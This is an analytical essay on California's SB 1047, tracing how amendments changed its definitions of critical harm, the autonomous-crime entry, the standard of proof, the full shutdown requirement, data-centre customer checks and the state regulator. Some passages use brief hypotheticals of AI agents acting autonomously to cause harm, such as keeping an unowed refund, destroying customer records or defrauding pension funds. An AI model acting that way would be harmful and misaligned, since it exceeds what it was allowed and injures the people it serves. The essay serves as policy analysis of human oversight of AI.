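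The entry for comparable threats let the state deal with dangers nobody had foreseen, but it gave developers little help in designing a test. Chamber of Progress told the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm "and many inconceivable ones". That exaggerates the bill as a whole but is a fair complaint about this entry. The California Legislature's 16 April text referred only to "other threats". The word "grave", added by 5 June, narrowed the entry slightly.

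### The $500 million floor

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, supported SB 1047 but wanted it to cover more harms. In comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, the institute asked Wiener to drop the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. It also asked him to include property damage from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the bill covered only if they caused mass casualties.

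The institute called the $500 million figure "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing. It was right about testing. A laboratory can check whether a model finds and exploits a flaw in the software that runs a water plant, but not whether the resulting attack would cause $50 million or $5 billion in damage, because that depends on how many plants use the software, how quickly their operators react and who is attacking. The institute wanted developers to address the ability itself, however much damage it might eventually cause.

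Without a minimum, though, the list would have covered almost any capable model. An AI agent that kept a $40 refund it was not owed would arguably have committed theft, and the bill would have counted that as a listed harm, just as it would a nerve-gas attack. A lower minimum would have avoided this problem, but the institute did not ask for one.

There was also a reasonable case that $500 million was too low, at least for someone worried mainly about disasters that kill millions of people. Such a person could think that damage at that level did not justify restrictions on open-weight release. How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. If models that can do $500 million of damage in one attack appear only shortly before models that can double a competent country's capacity for cyberattacks, a law triggered by the first kind of model would not take effect much earlier than one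 triggered by the second.

Wiener granted neither request. His 5 June amendments instead raised the minimum with inflation from 2026. In August the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) still gave "at least $500 million in damages" as part of the definition, and the California Legislature kept the figure in the text it sent to Newsom. The definition for weapons never included property damage. If a radiological bomb had contaminated the Port of Oakland and cost $5 billion without killing anyone, the state would have had to argue that this was a comparable harm. The institute supported the bill anyway, and its representative, Landon Klein, said so at the 18 June hearing, according to CalMatters.

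### When a model commits a crime

Most crimes require a mental state as well as an act. A traveller who takes the wrong suitcase by mistake has not stolen it, because theft requires intent to steal. The spring texts covered conduct by an autonomous model "that would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human". A developer could have argued that its model intended nothing and that the conduct alone was not a crime.

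The California Legislature's 5 June text added the words "with the necessary mental state" after "human". This gave the state less to prove, because nobody had to find intent in the machine, only to imagine a person who did the same thing on purpose. MultiState described the change as a mental state requirement, which makes it sound as if the state had more to prove.

The drawback is that many accidents would be crimes if a person had caused them deliberately. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's data centres misreads an instruction and destroys customers' records worth $600 million. A human who did this deliberately would have committed a crime, so the malfunction would have counted as autonomous crime. That may well be the right result for a law about catastrophes, but developers could easily have missed it.

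On 5 June, Wiener also required that the conduct cause bodily harm, theft or harm to property, which excluded conduct that only caused disruption. For example, a model that phoned false bomb threats to airports for a week might cost airlines $500 million, and such threats are a crime in California, but nobody would be hurt and no property would be damaged or stolen.

Two weeks later the committee deleted those conditions and limited the entry to serious or violent felonies. California courts use these established legal categories mainly to lengthen the sentences of repeat offenders. They include murder, arson, robbery and kidnapping, but not ordinary fraud, embezzlement or computer hacking. An AI that tricked pension funds out of $2 billion would have met the 5 June definition but not the 20 June one. This was a serious loss of coverage, because theft by deception is among the more plausible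 ways for software to do enormous damage on its own. The committee's staff did not mention the loss in their analysis. The state could have relied on the entry for comparable harms, but a defendant would have pointed out that lawmakers had just removed theft from the list.

The final text reversed the change and covered any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if it results in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. It also replaced "autonomously" with a description of a model acting with limited human oversight. SB 53 instead names the crimes, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised as murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense".

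### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

Until June the bill used both "critical harm," meaning any of the harms it listed, and "hazardous capability," meaning a model's capacity "to be used to enable" one of them. Staff of the California Legislature's privacy committee thought that alternating between the terms complicated the bill, so they dropped "hazardous capability" and rewrote the duties around the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The rewrite also changed what a developer had to show.

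A capability is a property of the model, and security measures and filters don't remove it. Risk also depends on how the model is protected and who can use it. Two companies could have identical models, each able to guide a trained chemist through making a nerve agent. Suppose one company keeps the weights on a guarded server, screens every request and sells access only to hospitals it has checked, while the other publishes the weights. The risks would be very different, and under the 20 June text only the first company would have had a good chance of showing that its risk was reasonable.

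The earlier versions already made some allowance for safeguards. A developer could promise in its protocol either that the model would have no hazardous capability or that safeguards would prevent critical harms, and the bans on training and release applied only if an "unreasonable risk" remained. On 5 June Wiener softened the promise about safeguards to require only that they prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harms, rather than the harms themselves. The committee's rewrite went further in the same direction.

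The testing requirements changed most. The old protocol had to specify test results that would show the model had no hazardous capability and was not close to having one, with a margin for safety. The amended bill instead required results that would show no unreasonable risk, and it no longer required an explicit safety margin.

Whether this was an improvement depends on how much one trusts developers' estimates of risk. A tester can check a capability fairly directly by seeing whether the model succeeds at a task. To estimate risk, a developer also has to judge how many people would attempt an attack, how skilled they would be and how often they would get past its filters. A company that wants to release a product can dispute those estimates much more easily than a failed test. But a rule based on capability alone gives a company no reason to spend money on security, and risk is what the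 public cares about.

The rewrite left two clauses inconsistent with the rest of the bill. Under one clause, developers still had to consider modifications that "may generate hazardous capabilities", a term the bill no longer defined. The other required developers to assess before release whether a model was reasonably capable of *causing* a critical harm, while the ban on release covered models that might "cause or enable" one. Read literally, the assessment could have left out misuse by other people, such as a terrorist who learns from a model how to make a weapon, because the model would enable the deaths rather than cause them. Such misuse was the bill's main concern. The final text corrected both clauses.

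### Harms that people could cause without the model

From March until the committee's amendments, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Developers therefore did not have to answer for help that made little difference. A model would not have had a hazardous capability if it supplied in a minute a method that anyone could find in an afternoon of searching, but it would have if it let one graduate student do in two months what had taken a team of specialists five years.

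The original comparison was with a world without covered models, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival's covered model gave the same help. Wiener relaxed this on 5 June by allowing a comparison with models that qualified for the exemption.

The privacy committee's staff objected that the test was too broad. They wrote that the bill might not cover, for example, an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

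The objection is sound, although the example is a little strange. One robot with a knife would hardly do $500 million of damage, so the spree would probably not have been on the list of harms anyway. People already commit arson, break into computers and steal large sums without AI, and a developer could have said so about almost any crime its model committed. The test worked for misuse, where the worry is that a model makes things easier for somebody who already wants to do harm. When a model acts by itself, there may be no such person, and the harm is no smaller because a human could have done the same.

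Wiener and the sponsors told the staff that they had meant the test to cover information that people could easily find elsewhere, for example online. The committee therefore replaced the test with an exclusion from critical harms for those "caused or enabled by information that a covered model outputs" if the information was "otherwise publicly accessible". Because the new exclusion applied only to information, it did not exempt harm from a model's actions, such as the stabbing by a robot.

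The staff called their own solution "imperfect" and described two flaws in it. One, they wrote, was that advanced AI would in effect inherit some of the protections of Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. The comparison is loose, since Section 230 protects companies that host other people's words and a model produces its own. But the worry is understandable, because once somebody had posted bomb-making instructions on an obscure forum, no developer would have been responsible for a model that repeated them.

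The other flaw was that information found online might have come from another advanced AI. If a dangerous model revealed a method and a user posted it online, every later developer could treat the method as public. The old test had this weakness too, but it did not let a developer rely on information that people could get only by asking a rival's covered model. The new wording arguably did, because a chatbot that anyone can use is also publicly accessible.

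The exclusion's wording also left unclear whether a usable plan assembled from public facts was itself public, a problem the staff did not raise. Suppose that forty scientific papers together contain everything needed to make a pathogen more dangerous. A model collects the relevant steps, translates two of the papers from Russian, resolves their contradictions and identifies why the user's experiment failed last week. Under the old test, this was clearly a hazardous capability if it made the work much easier. Under the exclusion, the developer could have argued that each fact was public, and a prosecutor would have replied that the model had provided the finished plan, which was not public anywhere.

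The staff recorded Wiener's commitment to keep refining the exclusion, and he did so in August. Calvin listed the change among that month's clarifications. Under the final text, the exclusion applied only if the information was reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. This dealt with the rival's chatbot and helped with the forty papers, since most people could not find and read them all. SB 53 handles the forty papers better. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its exclusion applies only if the information is public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A step-by-step plan would therefore not be excluded just because the facts in it were scattered over forty papers.

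### How sure did a developer have to be?

Before 5 June, a developer that wanted the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The same standard applied to the tests in a safety and security protocol, so it also affected developers that did not seek an exemption. The bill's 5 June text replaced it in both places with a requirement to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one.

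The text that the Senate Judiciary Committee amended in April already required "reasonable assurance" that a developer following its protocol would avoid or contain hazardous capabilities. A few lines later, it required the tests to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. Wiener thus brought two standards in the same protocol into line. He also added a definition of reasonable assurance, but it stated only that the term "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", not how much assurance was enough. Financial auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence that a company's accounts contain no serious errors, and a court might have borrowed that meaning.

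An example shows how the two standards could differ. Suppose a laboratory tests whether its finished model can produce complete and correct instructions for a biological weapon. Experts make 300 independent attempts to obtain them, some with specially fine-tuned copies, and every attempt fails. The true success rate could still be above zero. By a common statistical rule of thumb, after *n* attempts without a success, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 3/300, or 1 per cent.

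Under the March wording, a critic could say that the laboratory had not excluded the possibility. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a person who tried 100 times would have a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, of succeeding at least once. The laboratory could pay for 3,000 attempts and lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, but at that rate somebody who tried 1,000 times would have the same 63 per cent chance, and no amount of testing would bring the limit to zero.

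Under the 5 June wording, the laboratory has a much better argument. Its experts were more skilled than most attackers would be, and all of them failed. If it can also show that the model gets several necessary steps wrong, a sensible person would feel assured, and the definition expressly does not require practical certainty.

A judge might have accepted the same evidence under the old wording, since "reasonably" qualified that standard too. The change probably mattered most to the person signing the certificate under penalty of perjury, because swearing that the evidence gives reasonable assurance is easier than swearing that one has excluded a possibility.

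If the model had instead got nine of the ten necessary steps right in 12 of the 300 attempts, it would have come close to a hazardous capability, and the laboratory would have had trouble meeting both the March and the 5 June standards. The 20 June text no longer referred to coming close. Under that text, the laboratory could argue that the remaining risk was reasonable because the missing step was the hardest one and its filters blocked such requests anyway. For a model like this, the committee's switch from capability to risk made a bigger difference than Wiener's new standard of proof.

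The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill made it "impossible" for developers to rule out hazardous capabilities. This was its catch-22 argument about training, and a less strict standard of proof could not resolve that problem.

Other complaints were about vagueness. In April the Senate committee's staff noted that reasonableness is a familiar standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. But they said it appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that the bill was arguably hard to interpret, and they wanted concrete benchmarks to help both prosecutors and developers. The June amendments did not provide them, and in one respect made the problem worse. A developer now needed reasonable assurance that there was no unreasonable risk, which required two judgements about reasonableness.

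The Chamber's coalition told the California Legislature's privacy committee in June that the bill contained "vague and impractical" requirements, some of which might be technically infeasible. Ronak Daylami said at the hearing that the committee's amendments did very little about "regulatory uncertainty". Both criticised the bill as a whole without singling out the definition of reasonable assurance, although it is an obvious example of what they meant.

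The case for the vaguer wording is that nobody in 2024 could have specified the right test scores for models that did not yet exist. A reasonableness standard becomes stricter as testing improves, without new legislation, and courts already apply such standards to doctors and engineers. According to CalMatters, Wiener told the committee that the purpose was to reduce risks, "not eliminate" them, and that he meant a concrete danger rather than a remote or theoretical one. "Reasonable assurance" suits that purpose better than "exclude the possibility".

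MultiState listed the new standard among the changes Wiener made in response to industry feedback. That is probably right, since opponents had attacked the requirement to rule out dangers and the new definition expressly does not require certainty. But the record does not show who proposed the phrase, and the coalition that had complained most loudly did not welcome it. In August Wiener replaced the standard with a duty of reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

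## The shutdown requirement and the duties of data-centre operators

SB 1047 required developers to be able to switch a model off, which the bill called "full shutdown", in case it proved unsafe despite their reasonable assurance that it was safe. A developer had to have this capability before it started training the model, and its safety and security protocol had to describe when it would use it. Operators of large computing clusters needed a similar capability for their customers' models.

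### Every copy on a "person's" machines

The California Legislature's 16 April text defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers and storage devices in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The text that the Senate Judiciary Committee amended on 8 April had the same definition. The bill defined a person as any individual, company, association or other nongovernmental organisation. Read literally, the bill required a developer to be able to stop every copy in the world except those on government machines.

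A developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down the copies other people have downloaded. The program that runs a downloaded model can be very short, and Howard noted that the one for Llama 3 was under 300 lines. A developer could add a line that checks for a stop signal, but any user could delete that line or disconnect the computer from the internet.

The duty began before training and lasted until the model qualified for the limited duty exemption. A company could have trained a model lawfully, with every copy on its own servers, and then broken the law by publishing the weights, because it could no longer shut the model down. Open-weight developers therefore read the definition as a ban on release. MultiState reported their worry that only closed models could meet the requirement, and Howard had listed "mandatory shutdowns" among the burdens on open-source developers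 in his April submission. Even on this reading, a developer could have released a model that it had shown to be harmless, since the exemption lifted the duty.

The bill's defenders thought the critics had misread it. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* said the requirement applied only to copies of a model that the company still possessed. Wiener said the same in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, and added that the provision was "more friendly to open source developers than closed source developers", because the duty ended when a developer released its model.

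In his letter, Wiener described the duty as covering models held by "the original non-derivative developers", which was probably what he had always meant. The definition's mention of computers "remotely provided by agreement" supports this reading, since it makes most sense as a reference to servers that the developer rents. But the text referred to "a person", not "the developer", and a company about to spend $100 million on training could hardly rely on a letter from the bill's author. Sixteen days after the letter, Wiener added almost the same wording to the bill.

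### The licence exclusion of 5 June

The California Legislature's 5 June text replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". A nonderivative model developer was the company that had trained the original model, so the shutdown requirement no longer covered copies on users' own computers.

Copies on rented computers were harder to deal with. Many people who download a large model run it on a cloud company's machines, and under the new wording those machines still counted if they formed part of a computing cluster. Wiener therefore added an exclusion for models obtained under licences that were neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. An ordinary open licence meets both conditions, because anyone who accepts the published terms may use the model.

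The exclusion was sensible in principle, because a developer can insist on keeping an off switch when it negotiates with a single customer but not when it offers the same terms to the whole world. The wording was still awkward in at least two cases. Meta's licence for Llama 3 was open to nearly everyone, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission, which Meta was free to refuse. If Llama 3 had been a covered model, the exclusion would have applied to most copies but not to those companies' copies. The wording might also have helped developers of closed models. Subscribers to a commercial chatbot usually accept standard terms without negotiating, so its developer could have argued that the exclusion covered them, which would have defeated the purpose of the requirement.

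In its June letter to the Assembly's privacy committee, CalChamber called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted" and "altogether insufficient". It was right about the drafting, but the second complaint is weaker because the amendment exempted ordinary downloaded copies, the case that had caused the alarm.

Mowshowitz considered the change a clarification of what the bill had always meant. He wrote that nobody can shut down a model after its weights are public, so open models could not meet the safety need behind the rule and had received an exception instead. Wiener similarly narrowed the duty to report safety incidents, so that it covered derivatives only if they were in the developer's custody, control or possession. Mowshowitz thought that this, too, undermined the bill's safety purpose.

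### The committee's definition

Two weeks later, the committee replaced the whole definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the shutdown requirement as "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community" and quotes CalChamber's complaint before explaining the amendment. The link between criticism and change is therefore clear in this case. A full shutdown now meant stopping any of the following:

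- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model;
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer".

The amendments removed the licence exclusion because the control test made it unnecessary. A downloaded copy counted as a derivative, and the original developer did not control it.

The committee's staff explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of the model itself. The definition required only that the model stop, so it allowed this even though it didn't mention hardware. A company could comply by being able to end the program or cut the power to its servers. CalChamber had written that developers must build shutdown capabilities "into their models", but under the new definition they did not have to.

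The new definition also had two small faults. "Any of the following" could be read to mean that a developer needed only to be able to stop its training run, even if it could not stop the finished model. The phrase "a developer" had the same problem as the earlier "a person", though on a smaller scale. If Google had downloaded Meta's covered model, that copy would have been under the control of "a developer", but not the one that made it. A court would probably have read both phrases sensibly. The August amendments corrected them by requiring the shutdown of training and of all models and derivatives under the particular developer's control.

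Howard objected to requiring developers to have a shutdown capability before training. He argued that a model still in training does nothing in the outside world, so there is nothing dangerous to stop. He made an exception for developers that connect a model to outside systems during training, but he would have regulated that as deployment. The exception matters more than he suggested, because developers increasingly train models by having them write and run code. Stopping a training run is also one of the easiest precautions in the bill, since developers already do it whenever hardware fails.

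### A model with 40,000 downloads

A hypothetical case illustrates the effect of the three definitions. A company trains a covered model, runs a chatbot on it and publishes the weights under an open licence. In the first month, 40,000 users download the model. A few large businesses also negotiate their own licences. The company then discovers that the model can guide an amateur through an attack on a city's water supply.

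| Where the copy runs | 16 April, read literally | 5 June | 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own or rented servers | Must be able to stop it | Must be able to stop it | Must be able to stop it |
| A user's own computer, under the open licence | Must be able to stop it | Outside the duty | Outside the duty |
| A cloud company's cluster, rented by a user under the open licence | Must be able to stop it | Outside the duty, because of the licence exclusion | Outside the duty |
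| A cloud company's cluster, rented by a business with a negotiated licence | Must be able to stop it | Must be able to stop it | Outside the duty, unless the developer controls the copy |

Under the June committee text, the company can comply fully by switching off its chatbot and its internal copies. The 40,000 downloaded copies keep running, and any user can pass them on.

This also partly addresses a fear among smaller companies. According to CalMatters, the witness from the San Diego weather company told the committee that small firms could not build on a large model if somebody else's misuse might lead to its shutdown. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported in September that Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, had raised the same objection. After June, a firm that ran its own copy of downloaded weights had little reason to worry about the developer's shutdown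 duty. A firm that used the model through the developer's servers was still exposed, but it already depended on that developer to keep the service running.

At the hearing, Ronak Daylami of CalChamber accepted that the amendments clarified the requirement's scope, but still objected that a developer might have to shut down harmless uses of a model along with dangerous ones. The definition covered all derivatives under the developer's control, so the developer had to be able to shut down a hospital's transcription tool as well as a malfunctioning agent. But the bill required only the ability to shut everything down. The developer wrote the conditions for a full shutdown into its own protocol, and could stop only the agent.

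### The ban on release still counted the downloaded copies

After the committee's amendments, the shutdown requirement no longer prevented open release, but a larger obstacle remained. A developer could not make a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "or covered model derivative" could cause or enable a critical harm. This clause included derivatives outside the developer's control, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model still had to consider the risk from copies and other people's fine-tunes that it no longer had to be able to shut down.

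The decision was also harder for open-weight developers because they could not shut those copies down. A closed developer with an identical model could tell the state that it would shut the model down as soon as a problem appeared. An open-weight developer could not offer that safeguard, so its risk was higher and more likely to be unreasonable.

In the same set of amendments, the committee made this ban firmer. It replaced the 5 June wording, which told developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, with a direct prohibition. The staff had looked up "refrain" in a dictionary and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best not to release such a model. That reading is strained, since "refrain from" in a statute ordinarily means "do not".

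Opponents who had read the bill closely focused on this kind of liability. In June, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". In August, Mozilla (2024), which makes the open-source Firefox browser, wrote that parts of the bill "as written and amended" would harm researchers and small businesses that depend on open-source technology.

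Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* instead identifies the duty to protect models from misuse and modification as the chief threat to open release. That seems wrong, at least for the June text, because the committee had limited that duty, like the shutdown requirement, to derivatives under the developer's control.

The committee's three-part definition was still in the bill after the Assembly Judiciary Committee's vote on 2 July, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which called the requirement a "kill switch". SB 53, as amended a year later by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The committee noted that, "unlike SB 1047", the bill did not require them to keep that ability.

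### What cluster operators had to ask their customers

A company that wants to train a covered model usually needs somebody else's data centre, so the state can also look for dangerous projects through data-centre operators. Wiener wrote in his open letter that he wanted to stop malicious actors from obtaining powerful technology by deception. At the June hearing he said that if someone buys enough computing power to develop a massive model, the cloud company should at least know who the buyer is. Banks have similar "know your customer" duties.

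The bill defined a computing cluster by its speed, as described earlier, and by its wiring: the machines had to be connected by a data-centre network faster than 100 gigabits a second. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to:

- identify the customer and its business purpose;
- record how it paid, including any bank, card or cryptocurrency wallet;
- obtain the email address and telephone details used to verify its identity;
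- log the internet addresses from which it used the cluster, with dates and times;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the Frontier Model Division or the Attorney General on request.

The duties of data-centre operators changed little between April and June. On 5 June, Wiener moved IP addresses from the list of details that operators had to collect from prospective customers to a separate duty to retain them. This was more logical, since a customer that has not yet used the cluster has no record of access, but, as Mowshowitz noted, it had no practical effect.

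Up to 5 June, the main question an operator had to assess was whether a customer intended to use the cluster to "deploy" a covered model. A customer planning to train a dangerous model and run it elsewhere could truthfully have answered no. In the 20 June text, the committee replaced "deploy" with "train". The staff did not explain the amendment, but "deploy" was probably a drafting mistake, because in April the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) had already described the duties as falling on companies that provided the computing power "to train such models".

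The correction created a gap. The new question covered only training, so it did not apply to a thief who had stolen the weights of a covered model and rented a cluster to run thousands of copies. The old question, which covered deployment, was aimed at that kind of customer. Asking about both training and deployment would have closed the gap.

Operators had also been required to confirm a customer's details and intentions once a year. The committee instead required them to check again before each use if a customer repeatedly used enough computing to train a covered model. Under the annual rule, if a drug company passed its check in January and a new owner ordered a second large run in March, the operator might not have noticed the change of ownership until the following January. The new rule was weaker for a customer with one continuous contract, because the bill did not define a "use" and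 a two-year rental might have counted as only one.

A more basic uncertainty was how long the training could take. In every version, the duties depended on whether a customer used computing resources "sufficient to train a covered model", but the bill set no time limit. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million chip-hours. A customer renting 20,000 chips would reach that total in 169 days, and one renting 1,000 chips would need more than nine years. Without a time limit, both would have sufficient resources. An operator would have had to choose a reasonable period itself, perhaps with help from official guidance, which the June text required it to consider.

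Finally, the committee rewrote the operator's shutdown duty. Earlier versions required operators to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", and defined a full shutdown in terms of models and all their copies. A data-centre company may not know which models its customers run or where the copies are. The 20 June text instead required operators to be able to shut down the *resources* being used to train or operate customers' models, although the staff's summary mentions only those used to train a covered model.

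The data-centre operators' shutdown duty was much easier to carry out than the developer's, since cloud companies already cut off customers who don't pay. The company that owned the machines could also have shut down some downloaded copies that were beyond the original developer's reach. But the duty applied only to customers renting enough computing to train a covered model, and running one downloaded copy takes only a tiny fraction of that.

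## The state regulator, its power over the thresholds, and outside audits

In the spring versions of the bill, the Frontier Model Division was a new state office that mainly collected documents and gave advice. Developers had to send it their safety protocols, certificates and incident reports, and cluster operators had to give it their customer records on request. In June the Assembly's privacy committee gave the division the power to change which models the bill covered, made outside audits compulsory and put a board in charge of the division.

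### What the Division could do in the spring

The California Legislature's 16 April text placed the Division in the Department of Technology, which ordinarily oversees the state government's own computing projects. The Division's main tasks were to:

- review developers' annual certificates and publish a summary of what it found;
- advise the Attorney General on possible violations;
- issue guidance, standards and best practices for preventing unreasonable risks;
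- publish incident reports with the developers' names removed;
- describe the kinds of AI incident that might justify a state of emergency, and what the Governor could then order;
- run an optional scheme for accrediting outside auditors.

The regulator also had to consult an advisory committee on open-source AI, whose work included proposing tax credits for developers of open models that the bill did not cover.

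The Division had no power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or impose a fine. If a developer's certificate looked wrong, the Division could tell the Attorney General, who could sue. It would have charged developers fees to cover its costs, but could have spent the money only if the Legislature appropriated it. Very few companies would have filed certificates, so the fees could have been high. If the Division had cost $5 million a year and received ten certificates a year, it would have had to charge $500,000 for each.

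The April text also required the Division to arrange confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law, to advise legislators on AI bills and to monitor AI markets. The California Legislature's 5 June text neither includes these tasks nor shows them as struck out that day, so they must have been removed on 30 April or 16 May. The 16 May amendments came from the Senate Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills cost, so the tasks were most likely removed to reduce the bill's cost.

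### From "implement" to "consider"

The Division had few formal powers, but it could have added to developers' duties by issuing guidance. Its guidance was part of the "covered guidance" that a developer without an exemption had to implement in full, and the developer's safety protocol had to meet any further criteria that the Division set in its guidance.

The rest of the covered guidance came from outside the Division, and in April the Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that nobody could tell what it included. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the coalition proposed that California wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work before considering safety protocols tied to the institute's standards. Meta similarly complained in its letter to lawmakers, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist".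 Waiting would have given developers a text to read before they had to comply with it, but it would also have made California's timetable depend on a federal body.

Wiener's 16 April amendments shortened the list but kept "industry best practices". The bill defined these as safety practices, precautions or testing procedures "undertaken by developers of comparable models" that were relevant to managing the risks of potentially hazardous models. Under a literal reading, any relevant practice that one developer followed could become a duty for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the US Senate that his company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. A rival that planned two months of testing would have had to argue that OpenAI's longer process was not a best practice.

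Competitors' precautions can also conflict. One laboratory might remove virology papers from its training data so that its model never learns the material, while another might keep them so that its model can recognise and refuse dangerous requests. A third laboratory could not do both, yet the bill required it to implement "all covered guidance".

Two catch-all clauses in the 16 April text also required developers to take other measures that were "reasonably necessary", including in light of guidance from the standard-setting organisations that Wiener had just removed from the definition. This was a milder duty, but it left open the coalition's question about which organisations counted.

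None of this changed on 5 June. Two weeks later, the committee deleted the term "covered guidance" and required only that developers "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and "other reputable standard-setting organizations". The bill still did not define a reputable organisation, but this mattered much less because a developer that read a standard and found it unsuitable could now record its reasons and take a different approach.

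If NIST had recommended keeping the weights of the largest models on machines with no internet connection, the 5 June text would have required a developer without an exemption to do so, even if it ran a chatbot that needed a connection. The 20 June text would have let the developer protect the weights another way. Ignoring the advice would still have been risky, because a court deciding whether the developer's precautions were reasonable would probably have asked why it had rejected NIST's recommendation.

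The bill also kept a role for competitors' practices. The Division had to propose jury instructions for cases under the bill, which the state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore. The instructions had to take account of whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of comparable developers. This used industry practice better than the spring definition did, because it let a jury treat a competitor's precaution as evidence without making it compulsory.

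The change to "consider" answered the coalition's objection more fully than the April amendment had. The committee staff's analysis did not mention the change or who had asked for it. The staff were rewriting much of the bill to simplify it, and the change may have been part of that work.

### The June package and the new board

The committee's other changes to the Division were larger, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee revised one of them on 3 July.

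| | 5 June | 20 June | 3 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Division explains what counts as a covered model | Division resets them by regulation from 2027 | No change |
| Outside audits | Third parties "as appropriate"; accreditation optional | From 2028, an accredited auditor's certificate before use or release | From 2028, an independent audit every year; no accreditation |
| Location | Department of Technology | Government Operations Agency | No change |
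| Supervision | No board | Board of Frontier Models | No change |

Staff of the California Legislature's privacy committee explained that the board was added because of the Division's new powers. The Division would now set the thresholds and accredit the auditors whom developers had to hire, so it could determine "which entities are subject to the provisions of this bill" and how strictly to enforce them. An office that decides whom a law applies to needs more supervision than one that mainly collects reports. The staff wanted transparency, accountability and public participation, and hoped that a mix of perspectives would keep the Division's work fair.

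Starting in 2026, the Board of Frontier Models would have five members. The Governor would choose three, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would choose one each. The Governor could also appoint an executive officer, subject to Senate confirmation, and dismiss that person at will.

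The Division moved up only one level, from the Department of Technology, which manages the state's own technology, to the Government Operations Agency, which includes that department. The staff did not give a separate reason for the move, but a board would have been an odd fit if the Division had still answered to the department's director.

The open-source seat gave a say to the people who had complained most about the bill. It did not guarantee them much influence, because they had only one vote in five and the bill did not define a member of the open-source community. A hobbyist who maintained a popular piece of free software would have qualified, and perhaps a Meta executive responsible for Llama would have too.

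The industry seat was more awkward because the bill had no conflict-of-interest rules of its own. The state's general ethics laws would have determined whether an OpenAI employee could help decide if the company's next model was covered. The bill also reserved no seat for experts in biological weapons or attacks on power grids, although its purpose was to prevent such disasters. Wiener promised to work out the board's structure and responsibilities in more detail, but its membership was the same in the bill's 3 July text.

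### Should an agency decide which models a law covers?

Until June, the Division could explain which models the bill covered but could not change the thresholds. The 16 April text required it to publish guidance by July 2026 on the "technical thresholds and benchmarks" that showed whether a model was covered. On 5 June Wiener reduced this to "information relevant to" whether a model was covered, presumably because he had deleted the similar-performance test, which left no benchmarks to explain.

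The committee turned this guidance into a power to make binding regulations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Division had to issue regulations updating both the compute threshold for new models and the fine-tuning threshold. If it missed the first deadline, the numbers in the bill would stay in force until it acted. The staff's summary says that the Division "may adjust" the threshold, but the bill required new regulations every year. The Division could presumably have kept the same numbers, but it would still have had to issue the regulations.

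In setting the thresholds, the Division had to consider:

- how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm;
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, industry, government and the open-source community.

The result had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. The staff concluded that the Division's discretion was "considerably constrained".

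That claim was too strong. In 2024 the Division could have cited the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations as a widely accepted international standard, or President Biden's threshold of 10^26, ten times higher, as the federal standard. Either would have satisfied the wording. The Division could not have used the scientific literature to choose between them, because no model had yet caused a critical harm and researchers disagreed about how dangerous the next ones would be.

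The Division could not change the $100 million condition, which limited the new models it could bring under the bill by lowering the compute threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $160 million, $100 million would buy 6.25 × 10^25, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have brought in only models above 6.25 × 10^25 operations. Once the price of 10^26 operations fell to $100 million, lowering the threshold would have had no effect on new models, though raising it could still have released models from the bill. The fine-tuning threshold had no cost condition.

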